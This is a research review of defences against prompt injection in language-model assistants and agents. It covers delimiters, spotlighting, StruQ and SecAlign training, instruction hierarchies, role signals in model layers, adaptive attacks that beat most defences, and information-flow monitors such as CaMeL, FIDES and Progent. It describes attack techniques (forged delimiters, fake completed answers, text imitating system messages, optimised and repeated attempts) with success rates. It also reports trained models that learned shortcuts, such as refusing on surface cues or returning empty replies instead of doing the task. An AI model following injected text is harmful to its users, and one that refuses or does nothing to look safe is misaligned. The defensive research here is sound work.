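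Newer models may be better at checking their own input. GPT-6 Astra flagged fewer clean pages than GPT-5.5 but missed slightly more injections. In the contract test, Haiku flagged a harmless instruction to AI reviewers in 80 percent of contracts. When Opus reviewed Haiku's alarms, that figure fell to zero. The pair still caught 90 percent of the attacks and cost less than a sixth as much as Opus alone. Screening 1,000 web pages cost $19 to $181 with the frontier models and about 18 cents with BrowseSafe-Guard.

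These results support using a guard model against careless attackers, but they all come from fixed attacks. Liu therefore calls such detection rates upper bounds. In the self-attribution test, one addition to the injected text cut detection from 100% to zero for one model and to a quarter for another. Better models aren't necessarily safer, because following instructions well can make a model easier to hijack. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that injections tended to work better on larger models. Developers have since trained models to resist injections, but attackers can also use better models to write them.

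It is also hard to know when a self-check is finished. Willison points out in *100 percent* that parameterized queries, applied correctly, fully protect a program against SQL injection, and that a developer who finds a mistake can fix it and restore full protection. But after developers reword a guard's prompt, nobody can tell how many other phrasings would still fool the guard.

### What a checker needs to escape the circle

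A checker avoids circularity if the text it examines cannot change the rule, the facts the rule uses or what happens when the rule is broken.

Fixed code meets the first condition. A function that looks for reserved tokens, role prefixes and long padding treats an email as data, much as a database treats the name O'Brien. An ordinary-looking email can evade the rule, but its text cannot change which rule the function applies.

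Each message's role and origin have to come from a record that the input text cannot change. The software should keep them in separate fields and never read them from the prompt. If an outside sender claims in an email to be the library's director, the claim stays in the body and the origin field still shows an outside address.

The model must not be able to override the stop. If the software only gives the model a "stop" tool, an attacker can use an injection to persuade the model not to call it. The code should withhold the message before the model runs, then show the user where it came from and which rule it broke. Only the user should be able to release the message, using a button in the interface, because an attacker can imitate a typed approval. The notice should not pass the withheld text to the model, because the injection would then reach the model anyway.

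Someone who can edit the checker's code or its list of markers can still disable it. But operators can protect code with standard measures such as restricted access, signed releases and stored hashes, none of which relies on a language model noticing the change.

A guard model can still help if it can only add stops. The software then stops a text if either the fixed code or the guard flags it. An attacker who fools the guard still faces the fixed check, so the combination never misses more attacks than the code alone would. Its false positive rate is at most the sum of the two rates. For example, if the code flags 0.5 percent of harmless texts and the guard flags 4 percent, the combined rate is at most 4.5 percent. Letting the guard cancel the code's alarms would lower the false positive rate, but an injected sentence could then make it cancel a justified alarm.

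## Trials of models trained to keep instructions and data apart

A structural check keeps oddly formed text away from a model. Developers have also tried letting the text through and getting the model to treat it as data, whatever it contains. This only works if the model has a signal that distinguishes instruction tokens from data tokens. Researchers have provided that signal through the wording of the prompt, reserved tokens, the vectors or positions of individual tokens, and separate input streams.

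### Delimiters and marks in the prompt

The simplest way to mark outside text is to put delimiters around it and tell the model what they mean. A 2023 course on prompt writing, presented in partnership with OpenAI, recommended this against prompt injection. Willison (2023), in *Delimiters won’t save you from prompt injection*, showed that this defence is easy to defeat. In the course's example, the model correctly summarised a text that asked for a poem. Willison got a poem by typing the delimiter inside the text. An application could prevent this by stripping delimiters from the text or choosing random ones for each request, so Willison also tried a text without any. This text contained a finished summary, as if the model had already done its task, followed by a request for a poem, and the model wrote one. Willison demonstrated each attack once and gave no success rate, but the second attack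 shows that preventing forged delimiters is not enough.

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, tested stronger versions of the idea at Microsoft. Spotlighting changes the outside text in a visible way and describes the change in the system message. It has three forms:

- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text.
- Datamarking replaces every space with a marker character, so the signal runs through the whole text.
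- Encoding converts the text into a code such as base64, which the model has to decode as it reads.

The researchers generated 1,000 documents, each with an injected instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, it obeyed the instruction roughly 50 to 60 percent of the time. A warning in the system message made almost no difference, while delimiters cut the rate by about half. Datamarking cut it to 3.1 percent and encoding to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents, the rates were 8.0 percent with datamarking and 1.8 percent with encoding.

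Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on four language benchmarks, but encoding lowered it sharply. GPT-4 handled encoded text on most of the benchmarks. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend encoding only for the most capable models and datamarking for the rest. They advise against delimiting, because an attacker who learns the system prompt can add matching delimiters.

Datamarking changes only the spaces in a text, so a forged chat marker without spaces passes through intact. Base64 encoding breaks up the markers of most chat templates because its output contains no angle brackets.

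It is less clear whether spotlighting teaches a model where text came from. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version that inserts a control token after every eight characters of an email. In these tests, the defence worked mainly by breaking up the usual tokens of an attack's trigger phrases, which made the model less likely to act on them. According to the paper, it is therefore likely to work poorly against attacks in some languages. If this explanation is right, the method makes injected commands harder for the model to recognise, and an attacker may be able to find wording that the model still follows despite the inserted tokens.

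### StruQ: reserved delimiters, a filter and training

Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024), in *StruQ*, put the signal in reserved tokens and trained the model to respect it. Their system is modelled on the parameterized query. An application supplies the instruction and the data separately, and a front end prepares them for the model:

1. It deletes the strings of the reserved delimiters from the data.
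2. It repeats the deletion until no delimiter is left.
3. It combines the instruction and the cleaned data, using reserved tokens to mark where the instruction, the data and the response begin.

The filter also removes double hash marks. These are ordinary text, but attacks that used them to imitate delimiters had worked fairly well in the researchers' tests.

The training starts from a base model and a public set of instructions with good answers. Half the examples stay unchanged, as do all examples without data. In a quarter, the data ends with an instruction from another example. In the remaining quarter, the data also includes a fake answer and imitation delimiters before the extra instruction. The target answer addresses only the genuine instruction. For example, if the instruction asks for a summary of an event listing, and the listing ends with a request for rhyme, the target is a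 summary in prose.

Each new delimiter token starts with the vector of the ordinary word or symbol it replaces, because this amount of training was not enough to learn a useful vector from scratch. Training then moves the two vectors apart.

The researchers tested the method on 208 examples, with an injected instruction to print a fixed word. The table gives attack success rates.

| Attack | Llama-7B | Llama-7B with StruQ | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B with StruQ |
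|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added instruction only | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Fake answer with the real delimiters | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Fake answer with near copies of the delimiters | 96% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| Text refined by another language model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| Text optimised using the model's internals | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

The result for near copies matters for structural checks because an exact filter misses them. Even the most successful of several variants, shown in the row, worked only 1 percent of the time. Training on many imitation delimiters had taught the models to disregard new ones. The optimised attacks, which were unlike anything in the training, succeeded much more often.

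StruQ seemed to have little effect on answer quality. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the Llama model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model in 67.6 percent of comparisons with StruQ and 67.2 percent without it. Jia and colleagues argue that a weak opponent can hide a loss of quality. When they compared a later StruQ model, based on Llama 3, directly with the same model before StruQ training, the judge preferred the StruQ version in only 21.6 percent of cases. After the training, the model's average score on seven language tasks fell from 0.65 to 0.54, and its accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 45 to 35 percent.

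They also replaced the single fixed word with a variety of injected tasks. On the multiple-choice benchmark, optimised attacks succeeded in 88 percent of cases before the researchers adapted them to StruQ and in all cases afterwards. These rates may be higher than the original 58 percent partly because the models and tasks differed, but in both studies StruQ gave little protection against an attacker who could run such a search.

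### SecAlign and the cost of a shortcut

*SecAlign* (2024) keeps the separation by delimiters but changes the training. StruQ shows the model only good answers. SecAlign pairs each with a bad answer, which carries out the injected instruction, and trains the model to prefer the good one. It uses a method called direct preference optimization. For an input *x*, a wanted answer *w* and an unwanted answer *u*, training minimises

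loss = −log σ( *β* log [*π*(*w*|*x*) / *π*₀(*w*|*x*)] − *β* log [*π*(*u*|*x*) / *π*₀(*u*|*x*)] )

Here *π* is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and *π*₀ is that probability before training. The function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* sets how strongly the preference counts. At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is about 0.69. If *β* is 1 and training doubles the probability of the wanted answer and halves that of the unwanted one, the loss falls to about 0.22.

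SecAlign's developers reported that optimised attacks never succeeded against it. In more varied tests by Jia and colleagues, they succeeded 72 percent of the time on the multiple-choice benchmark, and 88 percent once adapted. SecAlign was somewhat stronger than StruQ, but it reduced the quality of ordinary answers.

Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, traced much of this loss to the training data. SecAlign always puts the injected instruction at the end of the data, so a model can do well in training by ignoring the last instruction in the last message. When an agent starts work, that instruction is the user's request. SecAlign training cut a large Llama model's completion rate on AgentDojo tasks without attacks from 59.8 percent to 6.2 percent, and the trained model often returned an empty message. No attack on it succeeded, but this is weak evidence of resistance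 because the model rarely did anything.

Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the injected instructions at the beginning of the data. It also uses the model's own earlier answers as training targets, so the model does not also have to learn an older model's style. The table compares the results for Llama-3.3-70B with those for two commercial models.

| Measure | Llama, undefended | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
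|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed, no attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% | 80.4% | 92.8% |
| Attack success, AgentDojo | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Attack success, InjecAgent | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Attack success, SEP | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% | 52.6% | 74.6% |
| Success of optimised attacks | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% | not tested | not tested |

The rise in completed tasks is specific to this Llama model, which had often failed to produce a working tool call. On Qwen3.6-27B, Meta-SecAlign lowered task completion from 89.7 to 87.6 percent and attack success from 26.7 to 2.2 percent.

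The two commercial models resisted nearly all the attacks on agents but followed most of the injected instructions in SEP, a benchmark that adds a small extra instruction to the data in ordinary language tasks. A low success rate for attacks on an agent benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model separates instructions from data in general. The model may instead have learned to recognise the kinds of harmful action that attackers typically request.

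Training can also help models handle harmless text that contains instructions, which often triggers false alarms in detectors. When asked to paraphrase imperative sentences, the undefended Llama model paraphrased 19.8 percent correctly, and the Meta-SecAlign version 78.9 percent. A structural check cannot improve how a model handles such text, because it can only let the text through or stop it.

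An operator who uses a trained model such as Meta-SecAlign still has to check for reserved tokens and re-encode or block forged markers. Meta-SecAlign's developers assume that the software assigns each text the right role and that no text can break out of its message, but the audit by Zhan and colleagues found common tokenizers and servers that let outside text break out.

### A hierarchy of instructions

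StruQ and SecAlign separate only two kinds of text, but an assistant may receive instructions from both its operator and its user, as well as text from strangers. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank these sources, with system messages at the top and tool results at the bottom.

A model should still follow lower-ranked instructions that are compatible with higher-ranked ones, such as a user's request that a car dealer's assistant answer in Spanish. The researchers therefore made two kinds of training example. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts and distributed them among the roles. They then trained the model to answer as if the whole request had been in the system message. For conflicting instructions, they trained the model to answer as if it had not seen the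 lower-ranked instruction, or to refuse if it could not proceed. They treated every instruction in a web page or tool result as conflicting.

Training improved resistance by up to 63 percent on attacks like those in the training data, and by up to 34 percent on other kinds, including injections through tools other than web browsing. Describing the hierarchy in the system message, without any training, worked far less well. The trained model also refused harmless requests more often in two tests, one with ordinary questions about its system message and the other with prompts that resembled jailbreaks.

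OpenAI used the method in GPT-4o mini, but Jia and colleagues found that a handwritten attack on the model scored 0.68 and 0.75 on their two benchmarks, where 1 means the model fully carried out the injected task. The hierarchy can help only if the injected text has a lower rank than the instruction it contradicts. The benchmarks join the instruction and the data into one prompt, and if that whole prompt went into a user message, the injected text had the same rank as the instruction. In that case, the result is a warning for developers who paste documents into user messages, but weaker evidence about injections in tool results.

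Later work has added more ranks. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five and finds no earlier published training recipe with more than four. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model trained to trust privileged labels gives more influence to any text with such a label, so correct labelling becomes a security requirement. A forged system message may become more dangerous as this training improves, unless software outside the model prevents the forgery.

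### What models learn in place of roles

A model can resist attacks in a test without having learned to use roles. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, tested this with a GPT-3.5 model fine-tuned on data like that of Wallace and colleagues. The system message told the model to refuse certain requests, and the researchers added a sentence lifting the restriction. The model should ignore this sentence in a user message but obey it in the system message, where it comes from the operator, who is entitled to lift the restriction.

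The fine-tuned model refused 99.8 percent of requests when the sentence was in the user message and 99.2 percent when it was in the system message. Before fine-tuning, the rates were 100 and 74 percent. The training had made the model less sensitive to roles, apparently because it had learned to refuse when either message contained a sentence of this kind.

Wang and colleagues then trained Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 harmless examples, so that the model could not succeed by memorising attacks. In each, the user's text could be read as data or as a request. In one example, the system message is an instruction to classify a question as factual, opinion or hypothetical, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?" The model should classify the question without answering it.

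Training improved resistance to attacks, but the model relied on two shortcuts:

- It treated certain types of task as instructions wherever they appeared. When the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages, its output hardly changed. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised resistance to one set of extraction attacks from 33 to 96 percent.
- It gave the most authority to text near the start of the input. In one test, adding general sentences before the main instruction cut the share of attacks it resisted from 100 percent to below 50. Shifting the instruction's position numbers, without adding any text, also weakened it, so distance from the start was at least part of the cause.

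The second shortcut could easily cause trouble, since many operators begin a system message with a few lines about the assistant's character before the rules.

The researchers could have kept adding examples to remove each new shortcut. They chose instead to strengthen the signal that separates the roles. A transformer receives a position number with every token, and normally the numbers run on from one message to the next. Wang and colleagues left a gap. If the last system token has position *k*, the first user token gets

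*k* + 1 + *d*

If *d* is 512 and the system message ends at position 40, the user message starts at position 553. The words within each message stay in the same order, so the model can still read them. The software assigns the position numbers, so nothing an attacker writes in the user message can close the gap.

The table shows the share of attacks that the models resisted after training on the original harmless examples, with and without the gap. The attacks come from two online games in which players try to extract a secret or gain access.

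| Attack set | Llama, ordinary training | Llama, position gap | Gemma, ordinary training | Gemma, position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, summarisation | 90% | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Gandalf, ignore instructions | 86% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Tensor Trust, extraction | 33% | 62% | 70% | 92% |
| Tensor Trust, hijacking | 33% | 37% | 37% | 50% |

The gap helped in most cases, though Llama did slightly worse on one set. Retraining the vectors of the delimiter tokens raised Llama's extraction result only from 33 to 35 percent, a much smaller effect than the gap had. On harmless password inputs, Llama's accuracy was 96 or 97 percent with a gap and 98 percent without. The experiment covers system and user messages in single exchanges, so it doesn't show whether a gap would protect an agent that reads many tool results.

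### A signal on every token and in every layer

A delimiter marks the edge of a message, but the tokens after it look the same as they would anywhere else. Several designs add the role to every token. Instructional segment embedding gives each role a learned vector and adds it to the input vector of every token in that role. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, suspected that this signal fades as it passes through the model, so they add a role vector again in every layer:

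*x′ᵢⱼ* = *xᵢⱼ* + *Sⱼ*[*kᵢ*]

Here *xᵢⱼ* is the vector of token *i* as it enters layer *j*, *kᵢ* is the token's rank, and *Sⱼ* is that layer's table of role vectors. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with three ranks, the tables contain about 400,000 numbers, or 0.005 percent of the model.

*ASIDE* (2025) rotates the vectors of data tokens instead of adding to them. A token in an instruction keeps its usual vector *E*, and the same token in data gets *R*(*E*), where *R* is a fixed rotation. Because the rotation is the same for all data vectors, it preserves the distances between them and the relations among words. It removes the overlap that Pant and colleagues identified at the model's input, but later layers still have to use the difference.

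To measure separation, Kariyappa and Suh used a score that Zverev and colleagues developed with the SEP benchmark. Each of its 9,160 items has a probe, which is a small extra instruction, and a witness, which is a word that the response should contain if the model carried out the probe. The experimenter runs each item twice, with the probe once in the instruction and once in the data. Then

separation = items with the witness only when the probe was in the instruction ÷ all items with the witness when the probe was in the instruction

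Suppose a model carries out 80 of 100 probes when they are in the instruction, and 20 of those 80 when they are in the data. Its separation score is 60/80, or 75 percent. A model that carries out only 10 probes in the instruction and none in the data scores 100 percent despite being nearly useless. The score should therefore be reported with the share of probes the model carries out when they are in the instruction.

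Adding the signal in every layer gave the highest separation on all three models that Kariyappa and Suh trained. They also ran an optimised attack with access to the models' internals. The table gives the attack's success rates after training on good answers only, as in StruQ, and after training on pairs of good and bad answers, as in SecAlign.

| Model and training | Delimiters | Vector on every input token | Vector in every layer |
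|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, good answers | 38.0% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, pairs | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, good answers | 88.0% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pairs | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, good answers | 77.0% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairs | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

The signal in every layer did best in all six rows. A vector on the input tokens alone beat delimiters on the two larger models but did worse on the smallest. The figures are comparable only within a row, because the search ran for 50 steps against models trained on good answers and 200 steps against the others. All the tests used single exchanges, not agents.

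Researchers have mostly not tested these architectures on forged markers. Kariyappa and Suh included a handwritten attack that imitates a completed answer, but it succeeded only 3.8 percent of the time even without a defence, so the test could show little benefit from adding one. A more informative test would follow Zhan and colleagues by putting the same forged marker into a tool result, once as reserved tokens and once as ordinary text.

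There is some reason to expect good results, since every token of a forged system message inside an email would still carry the email's rank. But Zhan and colleagues found that much of a marker's authority comes from the learned vector at its position. A model could receive the correct rank and still respond to that vector, especially if its training contained no forged markers.

*Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) replaces the single sequence with a separate stream for each role. At every step, the model reads from several input streams and writes to several output streams at once, so an agent could read a web page while still writing an answer. The paper argues that the separation also improves security. Text in a tool stream cannot enter the user's stream by imitating a message boundary. But the model could still learn to obey a plainly worded command in the tool stream, so the design would need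 the same tests as the others.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

In most of the favourable results above, the researchers fixed the attacks in advance. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted attacks to twelve published defences and beat most of them more than 90 percent of the time, using automated searches and a contest with more than 500 participants. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences.

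Three of the twelve defenses were spotlighting, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign. On AgentDojo, fixed attacks succeeded against spotlighting as little as 1 percent of the time, while attacks adapted to it succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Adapting the attacks to Meta-SecAlign raised their success rate from 2 to 96 percent. Against StruQ, the adapted attack worked in every case the researchers tried. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study by Pandya and colleagues in which attacks designed around the models' architecture had success rates as high as 85 to 95 percent against StruQ, SecAlign and a successor.

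On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent, while the human contestants collectively succeeded in all of them.

The result for spotlighting probably does not apply to all three forms of the defence. Nasr and colleagues describe it as marking text with special delimiters, the form Hines and colleagues had already advised against. Datamarking and encoding would need separate adaptive tests.

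Like the contestants in LLMail-Inject, the attackers could see the result of each attempt and try again, and they had plenty of computing power. Nasr and colleagues chose these conditions to test whether anyone could break a defence, however much effort it took. Success rates from such a search are not comparable with those from a single fixed attempt. But attackers can gain similar advantages by practising on a downloaded model, and *Meta-SecAlign* itself describes prompt injection as unsolved.

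Most of the attacks on the trained models imitated system-level prompts, which makes them relevant to structural checks. The reserved delimiters should have prevented this from working, but text that only read like a system message still influenced the models. A check for role prefixes would stop the versions that open with a label, but the tests don't show how well those attacks would work without the label.

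### Current models under repeated attempts

Companies keep most of their training methods secret, so outsiders can judge the results only by published tests. Narisetty and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for how often Shade, an automated attacker, succeeded against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, in coding tasks. The success rate was 4.7 percent with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63.0 percent with a hundred.

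If every attempt had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, an attacker would succeed about 38 percent of the time within ten attempts and 99 percent within a hundred. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that some scenarios were easy to break and others resisted almost every attempt. An operator whose assistant resembles one of the easy scenarios therefore faces a much higher risk than the average single-attempt rate.

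The later figures for Claude Opus 5 without probes show a similar pattern. Shade's coding attempts succeeded 0.56 percent of the time, but 200 attempts per scenario broke about a third of the scenarios. If the two sets of scenarios are roughly comparable, the success rate of a single attempt fell about eightfold between these models, while a persistent attacker's chance of breaking a scenario only halved.

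OpenAI also considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to a statement quoted by Narisetty and colleagues. An operator can make repeated attempts harder by limiting how many messages an assistant accepts from one outside source, but an attacker could get around the limit by using many email addresses or practising on a copy of the model.

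## Trials of controls outside the model that act on where text came from

An operator can assume that the model will sometimes obey an injection and limit what it can do as a result. Before each tool call, ordinary software checks whether text from a given origin is allowed to cause that kind of action. For example, it can let a stranger's email contribute to a summary but not start a payment. Narisetty and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection in agents as a problem of authorisation rather than of content, which is what detectors examine.

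### Integrity labels and the reference monitor

The idea goes back to a 1977 report by K. J. Biba on protecting data from improper changes. Every program and piece of data has an integrity level, which expresses how far it can be trusted. A program that reads data below its own level drops to the level of that data, and a program may not change anything above its level. For an agent, reading a web page lowers the integrity level of the whole session, which then may not authorise a high-trust action. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) gives the example of a program that fetches a page from an untrusted site and then gets an error when it tries to write to a destination that requires the user's level of trust.

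These rules need a component to enforce them. J. P. Anderson described one, the reference monitor, in a 1972 study for the US Air Force and set three requirements: the system must consult it on every access, attackers must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. In an agent, the monitor sits between the model and its tools. If the agent can also reach the bank through a general web browser that the monitor does not cover, the system fails the first requirement.

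### A payment after an outside email

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, put the rule into a form that software can apply. Each piece of text has the label *T* (trusted) or *U* (untrusted), and any combination that includes untrusted text is untrusted. With ⊔ for combining labels, the monitor permits a payment only if

label(call) ⊔ label(payee) ⊔ label(amount) = *T*

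Suppose a library's treasurer asks an assistant to summarise the day's mail. One email, from an outside address, contains a plainly worded request to pay 400 euros into an account.

1. The treasurer's request is trusted, so the session starts at *T*.
2. The assistant reads the email. The mail tool labels its body *U*, so the session drops to *U*.
3. The model obeys the email and proposes the payment.
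4. The monitor finds that the call has the label *U* and blocks it.

The email contains no delimiters, padding or role prefixes, and nobody has to judge whether the request is honest. But if the treasurer had asked the assistant to pay an invoice in the day's mail, the same steps would have blocked that payment too. CaMeL, FIDES and Progent, three systems from 2025, use different methods to block fewer of the actions a user wants.

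### How CaMeL, FIDES and Progent decide

CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues, keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL splits the work between two models. A planning model receives only the user's request and trusted information such as tool descriptions, and writes a Python program that fixes which tools the agent may call and in what order. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads untrusted text such as emails and returns values such as an amount. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the interpreter running the program tags these values with where they came from and who may read them, then checks the tags against a policy at each tool call.

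If the treasurer asks for a summary, the program contains no payment and no email can add one. But if the treasurer asks the assistant to pay an invoice, a hostile email could supply a false account number. The policy has to block this, for example by accepting account numbers only from the treasurer or a list of known suppliers.

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model choose each step after receiving the result of the last one. To keep the session trusted, the software hides untrusted fields from the model and gives it only variable names, which it can pass to tools. The monitor checks each tool argument separately, so it can require a trusted recipient for a message while allowing untrusted text in the message itself. If the next step depends on what a variable contains, the model can have a quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question about it,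 so that the hidden text contributes at most one bit.

FIDES also tracks who may read each piece of data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one document, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, the agent may send a summary of both only to Ben and Carla.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that keeps no record of where data came from. The system checks every tool call against rules about tool names and arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request alone. It can propose changes after later tool results, and a solver (a program that settles logical questions exactly) compares the old and new rules. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, but any change that would allow a previously blocked call needs approval. When the assistant reads the invoice, Progent's model would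 propose a rule that allows this payment, and the treasurer could accept or reject it.

### Results on AgentDojo

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent, and no injection covered by its threat model succeeded. It used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on GPT-4o against an attacker who knows which tools the agent has. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without the monitor, and none against FIDES with it. Hiding text in variables was not enough on its own, because the model could still open them and follow the instructions inside.

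AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successful attacks, but Costa and colleagues discounted them after inspecting the cases, which brought the count to zero. They also labelled every field that an AgentDojo injection targets as untrusted, so the labels were certain to cover the attacks. The result shows that the monitor enforces correct labels, but not how often an operator would assign them correctly.

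The next table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no monitor | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with monitor | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with monitor | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted fields lets the agent complete many of the tasks it loses under the monitor alone, except in travel, where GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks. Many of the lost banking tasks are like the treasurer's invoice case, in that the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Costa and colleagues count these failures as intended.

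Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent with GPT-4o, with little effect on completed tasks. On a second benchmark, ASB, it cut the rate from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. In both tests Shi and colleagues approved every proposed expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The first set of rules, without any updates, lowered the AgentDojo rate to 2.5 percent. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack succeeded, and only 6 percent of updates needed a decision. *Bounded Agents* (2026) also reports no successful attacks in another group's run of Progent with handwritten rules.

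Shi and colleagues left out two attacks that persuade the agent to book a different hotel from the one it should recommend. These attacks use only tool calls that the task needs, so no rule about tools and their arguments would stop them.

### A rerun on a small open model

These figures come mainly from fixed attacks, which had also made trained models look safe until Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to those models. Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks on Progent's rule-writing model and found that attack success rose only marginally. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues ran a similar test in which Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both acted as the agent and wrote the rules. Their adaptive attack tried to get the rule-writing model to permit the malicious action by presenting it as a necessary step that the user had already authorised. Their figures are averages over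 three runs, and the completion rates are for tasks under attack.

| Tasks | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, Progent | Adaptive attack, Progent | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

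The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one on average. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording made the agent itself less inclined to obey, so the low rate may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. They call the result one small data point, from a weak model, eight user tasks in each area and a single handwritten template. They ran no automated search and no attack confined to tools that the rules already allow. (They work at LaunchSafe, a company that is building security products on controls of this kind.)

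Progent impaired the agent much more than in the original tests. The agent completed about 40 percent fewer tasks and needed about 15 times as many model calls. A small model probably writes worse rules than GPT-4o, so these results may be a poor guide to how Progent performs with a current model.

### Work that the controls block

AgentDojo is an easy test of usefulness for these systems. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. They wrote 60 tasks that all require such changes and contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a request to log in before checkout. CaMeL completed a much smaller share of these tasks than of AgentDojo's because it depends on the initial plan. Progent's share also fell sharply, which Li and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of writing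 accurate rules for a larger set of tools.

Even a simple list of approved payees can block legitimate payments. In a small banking test in *aiAuthZ* (2026), a strict list blocked a first payment to a new payee and lowered task completion from 100 to 80 percent. The list had no security benefit in this test, because both of the 2026 models had already resisted every attack without help.

In a long session, untrusted labels also accumulate until the agent can do very little. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) call this label creep in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. In their simulations, the loss of usefulness depended strongly on how the agents and tools were connected. Dividing work among separate sessions can help, as can asking a person to approve an action. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) proposes counting the tasks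 an agent completes with at most *k* policy-breaking actions that need a person's approval. At *k* = 0, the agent needs no approvals. With that measure, the treasurer would know how many interruptions to expect, which matters because people who receive too many requests start to approve them without reading them.

### Signed prompts and secret tags

The systems described so far rely on tools to report where text came from. Another approach attaches proof of origin to the text itself. A digital signature is a number that software computes from a text using a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the number fits that exact text. *Signed-Prompt* (2024) was an early version of this approach, in which software replaces commands in the user's request with signed forms and the model is supposed to act only on those.

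*FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses secret tags that change with every request. The model answers all the instructions it finds, including injected ones, but puts its answer to the user between tags reserved for authorised responses. Ordinary code then passes on only the text between those tags. In tests on InjecAgent with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, no attack succeeded. An attacker cannot guess the tags, but an attack could still succeed if the model mistakes an injected instruction for the user's and puts its answer between the authorised tags.

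In *Prompt Fencing*, Peh (2025) moved verification out of the model. Software wraps each passage in a signed "fence" that records the passage's source and whether it is trusted. A gateway checks the signatures and rejects the whole prompt if any is invalid. Injections against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 260 of 300 attempts without fences and in none of 300 with them.

This drop came from a new instruction telling the models to ignore commands in untrusted passages, not from the signatures. The 300 injections sat inside properly signed passages marked as untrusted, so the gateway let them through. That part of the defence works like the delimiters in spotlighting, which adaptive attacks defeated. Peh tested the signatures with a single forged fence, which the gateway rejected. Because the gateway rejects the whole prompt when it finds a false fence, a stranger could halt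 the service by inserting one, a risk that Peh leaves out of scope.

Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, tie signatures to permissions. When an agent derives a new prompt from an earlier one, the new prompt includes a reference to its parent, and

permissions(new) = permissions(parent) ∩ permissions(tool) ∩ permissions(organisation)

The symbol ∩ keeps only what all three allow, so permissions can shrink but never grow. If the treasurer's request to summarise mail gives no right to make payments, no prompt derived from it can have that right. The agent signs derived prompts with its own key, so a prompt it wrote under the influence of an injection still has a valid signature, but the missing permission stops the payment.

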